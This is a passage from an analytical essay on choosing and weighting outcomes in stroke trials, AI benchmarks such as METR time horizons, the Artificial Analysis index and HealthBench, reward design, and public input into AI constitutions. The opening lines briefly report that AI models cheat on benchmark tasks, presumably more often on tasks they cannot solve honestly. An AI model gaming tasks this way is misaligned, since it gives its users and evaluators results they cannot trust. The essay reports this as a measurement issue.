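METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure seems most sensible for someone deciding whether to give the model work, because a result obtained by cheating is usually no use to them. Models presumably cheat more often on tasks they cannot solve honestly, so leaving out the attempts where they cheat would make the remaining attempts easier than average.

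The spread is also partly due to a shortage of long tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, advises against taking the figure literally.

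### Weights in an overall index

An index combines several benchmarks into one number. Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index has nine tests in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Each category contributes 25%. Even equal weights imply that a one-point gain in science is worth as much as a one-point gain in coding.

Tests with few tasks can give each task a large influence. Dividing a test's weight by its number of tasks shows how much one more success adds to the index:

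| Test | Tasks | Weight | Index points per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 1,000 | 10% | 0.01 |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 100 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (computer tasks) | 66 | 10% | 0.15 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 70 | 15% | 0.21 |
| CritPt, hard subset (physics problems) | 40 | 10% | 0.25 |

One physics problem therefore counts as much as 25 expert questions. This weighting could be reasonable, since the physics problems are harder and may be better evidence of what a model can do in research. But it results from the size of each test as well as from any view about the value of physics.

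Selecting tasks also changes what a score means. Artificial Analysis dropped 30 of the 70 CritPt problems from the index because seven leading models had solved them in all five attempts. A model that solves those 30 and half of the others would score 71% on the full set but 50% on the hard subset. The hard subset distinguishes better between leading models, while the full set better indicates how many of the problems a user could expect the model to solve.

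Whether different weights would change a ranking depends on how uneven the models are. If one model is better in every category, it wins with any positive weights, just as surgery in DESTINY II won with any scores that followed the order of the disability scale. Sebastian Raschka lists the category scores for Mistral Large 4, a model with clear strengths and weaknesses:

| Weighting | Score |
|---|---|
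| Knowledge work only | 40.6 |
| General only | 31.7 |
| Coding only | 18.9 |
| Science only | 13.0 |
| Equal weights | 26.0 |
| Half on knowledge work, the rest shared equally | 30.9 |
| Half on science, the rest shared equally | 21.7 |

Suppose another model scored 28 in every category. It would rank above Mistral Large 4 under equal weights, but below it if knowledge work counted for more than about 35% and the other categories shared the rest equally. An office choosing a model to prepare reports could therefore reasonably prefer Mistral Large 4, even though its equal-weight index is lower.

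Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indexes for different professions. The index for finance and accounting gives 30% to multi-step office work and 25% to business knowledge. The company bases the weights on how often real tasks in the field require each ability. These weights are more relevant to an accountant than equal weights would be, but they don't measure how much each ability matters. Detecting fraud may take up less of an accountant's year than formatting spreadsheets and still be more important.

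Rankings can also be stable when other details change. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the language models that grade some answers and updated one of the tests. Scores rose slightly, but the order of models stayed largely the same, with Claude Opus 5 first. This is some evidence that the ranking does not depend heavily on the graders, but it does not show how much the ranking depends on the weights.

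### Points for good and bad answers

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, scores answers with weighted rubrics similar to those that developers use as rewards. For each of its 5,000 health conversations, doctors wrote a list of criteria and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things an answer should not do. An answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of all the positive points available for that conversation.

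This makes a mistake's effect on the score depend on the total points for the positive criteria the doctors listed. Suppose an answer recommends a dangerous drug combination, worth −8 points. If the positive criteria add up to 20 points, the mistake lowers the score by 0.4. If they add up to 80, it lowers the score by only 0.1, although the danger to the patient is the same. Because no criterion can be worth less than −10 points, an answer can also always make up for a single error, however grave, by meeting one more criterion worth 10 points.

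Longer answers have more chances to meet criteria that earn points, so Artificial Analysis adjusts its HealthBench scores for length. This also requires judging how much extra reading a useful detail justifies, which a frightened patient and a doctor reviewing a case might disagree about.

Safety tests often use a plain pass or fail. In its safety report on GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI mainly reports the share of answers that are "not_unsafe", meaning they contain nothing the company's policy forbids. The company chose difficult prompts and warns that the failure rates do not represent ordinary use. Two models that each fail on 5 prompts out of 100 would both score 95%, even if one gave slightly too much detail about a minor offence and the other gave working instructions for a poison. Grading the severity of unsafe answers, as Yuan and colleagues did for GPT-5 and o3, would distinguish the two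 models.

Another option is a veto like the one in *V-Rubrics*, where one serious failure cancels everything else. In AutomationBench-AA, which tests models on office software, a model's score on a task is normally the share of objectives it completes. But if it breaks any "guardrail", a condition that was met at the start and should stay that way, it gets zero for the task. The score is therefore zero whether the model breaks one guardrail or five, and whether it sends an unnecessary email or deletes a customer's records.

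### The case for simple pass marks

Simple pass marks leave graders less discretion. A program either passes or fails a software test, so two laboratories that run the same tests on the same program should get the same result. Open-ended answers need a judge, which is increasingly a language model. Kalai and colleagues note that these judges sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as correct.

Different judges also make scores harder to compare. Artificial Analysis and Surge AI, the company that created GDP.pdf, use the same tasks but different judges, and they supply the documents to models in different forms. Artificial Analysis warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. For some of its other tests, Artificial Analysis uses three judge models to reduce bias towards any one model family, which should help unless all three tend to make the same mistakes.

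Pass marks are also harder to adjust to favour a particular model. A developer who can choose the weights after seeing the results can often find a set that puts its own model first. A pass mark fixed in advance leaves less room for this. This is a strong reason to have a simple main score, but the details can still be reported. SimpleQA publishes three shares and GDP.pdf reports both complete passes and partial credit, and neither practice weakens the pass mark.

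Automatic tests still involve discretion, because someone has to write them. A program can pass every automatic check and still be too badly written for anyone to maintain. METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole of their work than when it was scored automatically. FrontierCode 2.0, another part of the Intelligence Index, is meant to measure whether the maintainers of a software project would accept a change. Its designers worked with such maintainers to decide which faults should block acceptance and which should only reduce the score. The resulting score is closer to what a user wants, but it depends more on those maintainers' standards.

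### Whether benchmarks measure real work

Tasks that computers can grade automatically differ from most jobs. METR describes its tasks as self-contained, with clear instructions and clear criteria for success. It compares a 2-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in 2 hours, rather than someone who already knows the project. A model with a 2-hour time horizon therefore can't necessarily replace an experienced colleague for 2 hours.

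*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark with data OpenAI and Google have published on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reported for its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that the charts badly mislead readers about what AI can do now. The gap is too large to ignore, but Naam extrapolated the figures for the chart from a different index rather than using METR measurements of the models. Real workloads may also include tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses. The comparison gives more reason to think that the two kinds of horizon measure different things than to think that either is wrong.

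In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two in the title, which have the highest scores on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. So a model can lead an index and still fail a particular employer's test. Another employer might set a lower standard or have work that suits the models better.

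METR has begun to include more open-ended work in its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include scoring philosophical arguments, on which models did worse than people, and designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Deciding whether a design is useful is closer to the judgment research requires than a software test is, but the result is still all-or-nothing. If the staff had also rated how much work each design needed before they could use it, the next test could show whether models were getting closer to a useful design, even if they still hadn't produced one.

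## How to choose and check a target

Trials, clinical models, rewards and benchmarks all raise the question of which outcomes count and by how much, so one procedure can serve for all of them:

1. Name the decision that the target will serve.
2. Write out the state score of every outcome.
3. List the outcomes that get equal scores, and ask the people affected whether they agree.
4. Recompute earlier results under other defensible definitions.
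5. Find the break-even weight.
6. Fix the definition before seeing new results.
7. Publish the full distribution of outcomes.

A team can take the first five steps before it collects any data. Someone planning another trial of skull-opening surgery can try them on the published results of DESTINY II, and someone designing a reward can try them on answers from an existing model.

### Decisions, scores and ties

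The decision comes first because it determines which outcomes people need to compare. If a team skips this step, others may use its target for a decision it can't inform. For example, a model that predicts recovery only for patients who had an operation can't help a family decide whether to refuse one.

Writing out the scores makes the team rank every outcome, including death. An outcome with no score suggests that the team overlooked it. For example, a stroke study leaves out death if its two classes cover only levels 0 to 5 of the modified Rankin Scale (mRS).

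The scores should rate each patient's overall outcome rather than separate events. *A patient-centric paradigm and tool for clinical research* (Hamasaki, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a treatment that, among 100 patients, helps 50 and causes an equally important harm in 50. If the same 50 patients are helped and harmed, nobody benefits without being harmed. If the treatment harms only the other 50, it could be valuable to anyone who can identify in advance the patients it helps. A report that lists benefits and harms separately would show the same numbers in both cases.

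Hamasaki and colleagues point out that sorting outcomes into two classes treats each one as all or nothing, so a team that isn't sure how to rank the outcomes can't avoid the question this way.

The third step is to look for ties. The seven levels of the mRS form 21 pairs, and a cut at 0–2 scores both levels the same in nine of them. Some of these ties are acceptable, because the difference may not matter for the decision or raters may be unable to detect it reliably. The people affected can say which ties they object to. When nobody asks them, the objections tend to come after publication, as they did when surgeons counted survival at level 4 as a success.

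Ties can also remain after a team has tried to remove them. Hamasaki and colleagues discuss a possible trial of drugs to prevent pneumonia in patients on ventilators, where "clinical failure" could mean death, continued use of a ventilator or unresolved symptoms. They suggest four levels instead:

- alive without symptoms or a ventilator
- alive with one of the two
- alive with both
- dead

This separates death from the other failures, but a patient with lingering symptoms still gets the same score as one who can't breathe without a machine.

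### Trying other definitions

Recomputing earlier results with a different definition of the target shows whether a conclusion depends on the definition. ECASS III and PROACT 2, two trials of clot-dissolving drugs, both found a significant benefit when outcomes were divided at a single cut-off. Rebchuk and colleagues reanalysed them with utility weights instead, and neither trial showed a significant benefit with any of the nine sets of weights they tried. In ECASS III this is probably because the drug had mixed effects. Chaisinanunkul and colleagues note that treated patients had both more good outcomes and more poor ones.

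In other cases the choice of scores makes little difference. *Ceftazidime-avibactam as monotherapy or in combination for targeted treatment* compared one antibiotic with a combination in 123 intensive care patients with drug-resistant infections. The researchers found no significant difference between the treatments under any of three scoring schemes. The largest gap was 9.4 points, under the scheme that gave most weight to survival. This suggests that the choice of scheme didn't determine the result, but with so few patients, all three schemes could have missed a real difference.

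The alternatives should be definitions that an informed person might use for the decision. If any scores are allowed, the team can almost always find some that reverse the result. But if the team tries no alternatives, critics may later get a different answer from the same data, as happened with the definition of a heart attack in the EXCEL trial.

### The break-even weight

Trying a few definitions can miss the point where the answer changes, but a short calculation finds it. Let $\Delta_k$ be the difference between two options in the share of patients at level $k$. If the only score in doubt is the one for level $j$, the options are equally good when that score is

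$$u = -\frac{\sum_{k \neq j} s_k \Delta_k}{\Delta_j}.$$

In DESTINY II, surgery raised the shares at levels 3, 4 and 5 by 0.04, 0.17 and 0.15, so with death at 0 and the 2015 utility weights for levels 3 and 4, the break-even weight $u$ for level 5 satisfies

$$0.04 \times 0.65 + 0.17 \times 0.33 + 0.15u = 0.082 + 0.15u = 0,$$

so $u \approx -0.55$. Surgery stops being beneficial on average only if people value level 5 below this. In a time trade-off, a weight of −0.55 means that six and a half years at level 5 followed by three and a half years in full health would be no better than immediate death. The trial's 12-month results put the break-even weight lower still, at about −0.70.

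None of the national averages for level 5 discussed earlier is as low as −0.55, which might suggest that surgery is beneficial by anyone's standards. But the calculation holds level 4 at 0.33, and people who dread level 5 usually rate level 4 low too. The table keeps level 3 at 0.65 and varies level 4:

| Weight for level 4 | Break-even weight for level 5 |
|---|---|
| 0.41 (Japanese values) | −0.64 |
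| 0.33 (2015 weights) | −0.55 |
| 0.21 (Chinese values) | −0.41 |
| 0 | −0.17 |
| −0.04 (Taiwanese values) | −0.13 |

Hamasaki and colleagues call such a line between scores that favour one treatment and scores that favour the other a "tipping boundary". When Irie and colleagues applied Taiwanese values, level 5 averaged −0.31. This is above −0.55 but well below −0.13, the boundary when level 4 is at −0.04, so surgery did more harm than good with those values.

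The boundary is also uncertain because the trial was small. If level 5 has a weight of −0.1, a rough 95% interval for the gain from surgery already runs from −0.01 to 0.14. The best estimate still favours surgery, but the interval now includes a small net harm.

The same method gives the penalty at which gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini change places on SimpleQA. With the shares of right and wrong answers from Kalai and colleagues, and a cost of $c$ points for each wrong answer, the two models score the same when

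$$0.22 - 0.26c = 0.24 - 0.75c,$$

which gives $c = 0.02/0.49 \approx 0.04$. Since the published percentages are rounded, the exact figure could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.06. A penalty of 0.04 suits someone who wants an answer even when it has only a 1 in 25 chance of being right. Few people looking up facts would want that, so they can prefer the newer model without agreeing on an exact penalty. People considering skull-opening surgery have weights on both sides of the boundary, so they do need to settle whose weights to use.

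A break-even weight shows where the answer changes but not how much is at stake. Hamasaki and colleagues reanalysed DORI-05, a trial of two antibiotics for complicated urinary infections. They counted three kinds of bad event besides death: failure of the treatment, infectious complications and other serious adverse events. Doripenem failed in fewer patients than levofloxacin (81 against 113) but led to more infectious complications (23 against 5). The overall outcomes were:

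| Outcome | Doripenem | Levofloxacin |
|---|---|---|
| No bad event | 263 | 253 |
| One | 93 | 111 |
| Two | 16 | 9 |
| Three | 1 | 1 |
| Death | 1 | 0 |

With evenly spaced scores of 100, 75, 50, 25 and 0, doripenem and levofloxacin both total 34,100 points. Lowering the score for one bad event puts doripenem ahead, and raising it puts levofloxacin ahead. But changing that score by five points changes the difference between the drugs' averages by only about a quarter of a point out of 100. A doctor using these scores could reasonably ignore the difference and consider price or convenience instead.

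### Fixing the definition and publishing the results

One objection to trying many definitions is that researchers can pick the one that gives the answer they want. If a treatment has no effect, five independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, have a 23% chance of producing at least one. Definitions applied to the same patients overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but researchers would be just as tempted to pick the definition that suits them.

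The sixth step is the main protection against this. The team names one main definition in advance, lists the alternatives it will also report, and reports all of them, whatever they show. The DESTINY II investigators did much of this. They published their protocol and statistical plan, kept the planned cut-off for the main result, and also reported the less favourable cut-off at 0–3. If a team doesn't fix its definition in advance, readers can't tell whether it chose the definition for its merits or for its result.

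AI developers often can't keep a reward unchanged, because training may reveal an unforeseen flaw. They can still record each change and the reason for it, then test the new version on cases they didn't use to revise it.

The seventh step lets readers apply their own scores, which they can't do if a paper gives only a success rate or an odds ratio.

Rebchuk and colleagues suggest that stroke trials could report the mRS and a quality-of-life score as two separate main outcomes. This would separate a change in disability from the value people place on it. But if the two results conflict, a regulator still has to decide which matters more.

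### Who should set the weights

Each of the groups that could set the weights has some relevant knowledge, and each has gaps:

- **Patients** who live with a condition know most about it, but those who died or lost language can't answer.
- **The public** pays for shared health care and includes future patients, but most people are imagining states they have never experienced.
- **Clinicians** see many cases and how they develop, but their priorities can differ from those of patients.
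- **AI developers** know how a reward is likely to affect training, but they also have products to sell.
- **Users** of an AI system know what they need it for, but their choices can harm other people.

The DORI-05 scores treat the three non-fatal bad events as equally serious because clinicians in a survey rated them about equally important. Patients might not rate a failed treatment and a new infection as equally bad.

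A reasonable rule is to give most authority to the people who bear the consequences. If an outcome mainly affects one person and doctors can tailor treatment to each person, that person should set the weights. Likewise, a researcher who checks every answer from an AI system can choose a low penalty for its errors. But a user shouldn't be able to decide how much weight the system gives to the safety of strangers. A public process should have more authority than a company or a panel of doctors over choices that affect many people. Clinicians and developers are still needed to explain what the outcomes are like and to check that the scores have the intended effect.

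Critics also object that people's utility weights are unstable. Rebchuk and colleagues cite an analysis of AVERT, a trial of stroke rehabilitation, in which patients' weights changed between 3 and 12 months after the stroke even though their mRS levels had not. Patients may have adapted, or they may have improved in ways that the scale doesn't record. A weight measured at three months may therefore not apply to the rest of a patient's life.

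Because a patient's weights can change, it is better to ask more than once and report a range instead of a single figure. Going back to a cut-off would not solve the problem, since a cut-off also assigns weights and is stable only because it ignores what patients think. Comparing the patient's range with the break-even weight shows whether the changes could affect the choice of treatment. If a patient's weight for level 5 moves between 0.1 and 0.3, surgery remains the better choice at the 2015 weights for the other levels. If it moves between −0.4 and −0.7, the doctor should discuss it with the patient again.

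### One set of weights or each person's own

Regulators need a common set of weights to approve or reject a drug for everyone, and researchers need one to compare trials or rank models on a benchmark. But choosing one patient's treatment doesn't require a fixed set.

Lazaridis and Mansour (2021), in *To Decompress or Not?*, propose using the patient's own scores to decide about skull-opening surgery. A doctor describes the mRS levels, and the patient or a relative scores each one, with 100 for no symptoms. The doctor then uses the outcome shares from the trials to compare the expected scores with and without surgery. Lazaridis and Mansour illustrate this with four invented patients:

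| Patient | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Death | Surgery | No surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, aged 55 | 100 | 70 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 37.4 | 15.5 |
| B, aged 52 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| C, aged 44 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 29.0 | 9.6 |
| D, aged 74 | – | 80 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 31.6 | 13.8 |

Patient A considers level 4 hardly better than death and would presumably reject a trial that counted it as a success. Surgery is still the better choice for A, because it raises the chance of reaching level 2 or 3 from 21% to 43%. Patient B has the same chances as A but should refuse surgery, because B considers levels 3 to 5 worse than death. The expected scores can be compared only within a row, since each patient may use the scale differently.

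B's answer also has a break-even point, since surgery would be better if B scored death below about 4.9. B scored it 10, so a moderate error wouldn't change the advice. Lazaridis and Mansour describe B as opposed to surviving with any disability that prevents a full return to earlier activities. Level 2 means exactly that kind of disability, yet B scores it twice as high as death. A doctor who noticed this could ask B to clarify before relying on the numbers.

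The patient can rarely take part in such a conversation. Only 12 of the 112 patients in DESTINY II gave their own consent to join the trial, according to baseline data from Jüttler and colleagues. Lazaridis and Mansour concede that asking relatives for a list of scores in an emergency may be unrealistic or even inadvisable. They want researchers to test the method in a pilot study first, and they intend it to add to a thorough discussion, not replace it.

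The break-even weight could make the relatives' task easier, because they wouldn't need to give exact scores. They could consider whether the patient would have seen life at levels 4 and 5 as clearly better than death, clearly worse, or somewhere in between. The details would matter much only in the last case.

An average can conceal the people for whom this question matters most. Suppose that 60% of patients see some value in life at levels 4 and 5, and 40% consider it much worse than death. If everyone values level 3 at 0.65, the DESTINY II results give:

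| Patients | Level 4 | Level 5 | Gain from surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| 40% | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.13 |
| Average | 0.14 | −0.12 | 0.03 |

Surgery substantially helps or harms every patient in the example, but operating on all of them produces an average gain of only 0.03 per patient. Operating only on those who want to survive at levels 4 and 5 raises the average to 0.085, even counting the patients who don't have surgery. If the other patients made up 55% of the total, the average gain from operating on everyone would be slightly negative, and a ban based on that average would deny the operation to the 45% who would benefit.

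A regulator can use a common set of weights to compare treatments without forcing the same choice on every patient. Before rejecting a treatment because its average result is poor, the regulator should check whether a sizeable group of patients would benefit by their own standards. Reporting how the weights vary between patients, as well as their average, makes this check possible.

### Agreed outcomes and public input

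People agree more easily on what to record than on how to weight it. ICHOM (2023), an organisation that develops standard sets of outcomes for different diseases, recommends that stroke services record mood, thinking, pain, fatigue, communication and social participation as well as survival and movement, and that they use a short mRS questionnaire. Recording all of this would reveal many of the problems that a single mRS level hides. But only one of the 17 people listed in the working group is identified as a patient representative, and the set doesn't specify how much pain or loss of speech should count against better movement.

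AI developers have asked the public about broader principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a language model that researchers trained on a "constitution", a list of principles drawn from public input. The model showed less bias than a baseline model on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, maths, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing to answer. So public input need not make a model less capable, but these tests don't show whether the people consulted would approve of its answers.

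OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared public preferences with the company's Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to 5 to 20 requests. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

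Average agreement of 80% could mean that everyone disagrees with a fifth of the rankings, or that a fifth of people disagree with nearly all of them. Revising particular rules would suit the first case, and offering more than one default would suit the second. OpenAI acknowledges that for some disagreements no single default will satisfy everyone.

OpenAI adopted some of the changes suggested by the survey, postponed others and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. The public influenced the Model Spec, but OpenAI kept the authority to decide. It had some reason to, because participants judged single answers and had no occasion to consider risks such as large-scale political manipulation.

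People who approve of a principle can also disagree about how to apply it. *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss language model whose developers wrote a charter of values, surveyed Swiss residents and found that they generally agreed with it. The developers then used another language model to judge answers against the charter during training. Residents who support "fair and constructive group decisions" may still disagree about which of two answers best serves that aim, but the training uses the judge model's assessment.

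People might abuse such a process. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that citizens and a committee repeatedly draft, test and revise an AI constitution. In its tests, the constitution remained stable even when half of the citizens acted in bad faith, provided that three quarters of the committee seats went to people with good intentions. Selecting the committee well is crucial, because the result assumes that most of its members are trustworthy.

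People can still disagree after a fair process and full disclosure. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that publicly chosen principles govern a model's behaviour even when the user opposed some or all of them. Disclosure at least lets those users see which rule they object to and argue for changing it. Developers can also let users adjust settings that affect mainly themselves, such as how sure a model should be before it answers. They can't let users adjust rules about dangerous instructions, because those rules often protect other people.
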